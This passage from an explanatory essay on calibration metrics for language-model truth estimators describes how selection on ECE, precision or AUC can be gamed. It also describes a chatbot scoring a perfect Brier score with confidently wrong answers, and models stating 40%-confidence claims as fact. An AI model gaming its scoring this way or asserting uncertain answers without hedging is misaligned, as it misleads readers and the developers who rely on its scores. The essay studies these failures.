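Estimating the new rate without labels is much harder. Afrin and Shihab tried inferring it from the scores, which made the Brier score worse in 49% of transfers. They also prove that no such method can always succeed. Two subjects can have identical model inputs and scores even though a quarter of the statements are true in one and three quarters in the other. Any probability the method gives is then off by at least 0.25 in at least one of them. Jev's testers had the same difficulty and also found that a few labelled cases helped more than an algorithm without labels.

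### How selecting on one measure goes wrong

A developer who tries many versions of a model and keeps the one with the best score will exploit whatever weakness the score has, even without intending to.

Hedged estimates tend to score well on ECE. In one Truth AnChoring test, the researchers corrupted half of the training labels. On science questions, ECE still fell by 0.22, although AUC dropped by 0.15. On trivia questions, ECE fell by 0.23, compared with 0.17 with clean labels, so a developer selecting on ECE would have preferred the map trained on corrupted labels.

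Selecting an estimator by the share of its accepted answers that are right favours estimators that refuse more often. An estimator that gave 0.99 to the statement about water and 0.5 to the other nine would match B's 100% at τ = 0.9, but it would answer only one statement, while B answers four. The selection therefore has to take coverage into account.

Selecting models by AUC does not reward calibration, since halving all of B's probabilities leaves its truth AUC at 0.92. Training for AUC can make calibration worse. In Truth AnChoring, giving more weight to the ranking term sometimes improved AUC but made ECE unstable, because pushing pairs of scores apart distorts the probabilities.

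Even under a proper scoring rule, a model can score well without answering correctly if it is scored on answers it generates itself. A chatbot that gives an obviously wrong answer to every question, with a confidence of 0, gets a perfect Brier score, which is why the training reward above also includes correctness. This problem doesn't arise on a fixed list of statements, where a truth estimator gets a good Brier score only by giving high probabilities to the true statements and low probabilities to the false ones.

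### When the reader never sees the number

All of this assumes that the probability reaches the person who needs it. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) objects that with chatbots it usually doesn't. Suppose a model has 70% confidence in each of its answers to 50 questions and gets 35 right. It is perfectly calibrated, but if it writes "The answer is X" every time, its readers have no warning that some of the answers are likely to be wrong. In another example, a model gives 40% to the theory that the Sea Peoples caused the collapse of Bronze Age civilisations and spreads the rest over rival theories, but it tells a student who asks that the Sea Peoples caused the collapse.

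DeVilling blames training on human preferences, in which raters favour fluent and assertive answers over hedged ones. He proposes matching the wording of an answer to the model's confidence, with plain assertions above 90%, qualified ones between 60% and 80%, and open doubt below 60%. The paper is a conceptual argument and reports no experiment.

The objection is correct about chatbots, and it also applies to a truth estimator with a chat interface. It is less convincing as an argument against measuring calibration. DeVilling holds that better calibration metrics aren't the solution, but the proposed wording rules depend on a calibrated number. Under those rules, A would assert all ten of its verdicts without hedging, including the two wrong ones, while B would do so only for its verdicts on water and the Moon. DeVilling also prefers a forecaster who says "It might rain" to one whose 60%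 forecasts come true 60% of the time. That seems backwards, since "might" could mean 10% or 60%, and somebody deciding whether to cancel a picnic would want to know which.

A tester can measure how much is lost when a model puts its probability into words. Readers see only the text of an answer and estimate how likely it is to be true, and the tester compares the Brier score of their estimates with the model's own. If the model gave the Great Wall myth a probability of 0.60 and readers come away 95% sure of it, recalibrating the model won't help them.
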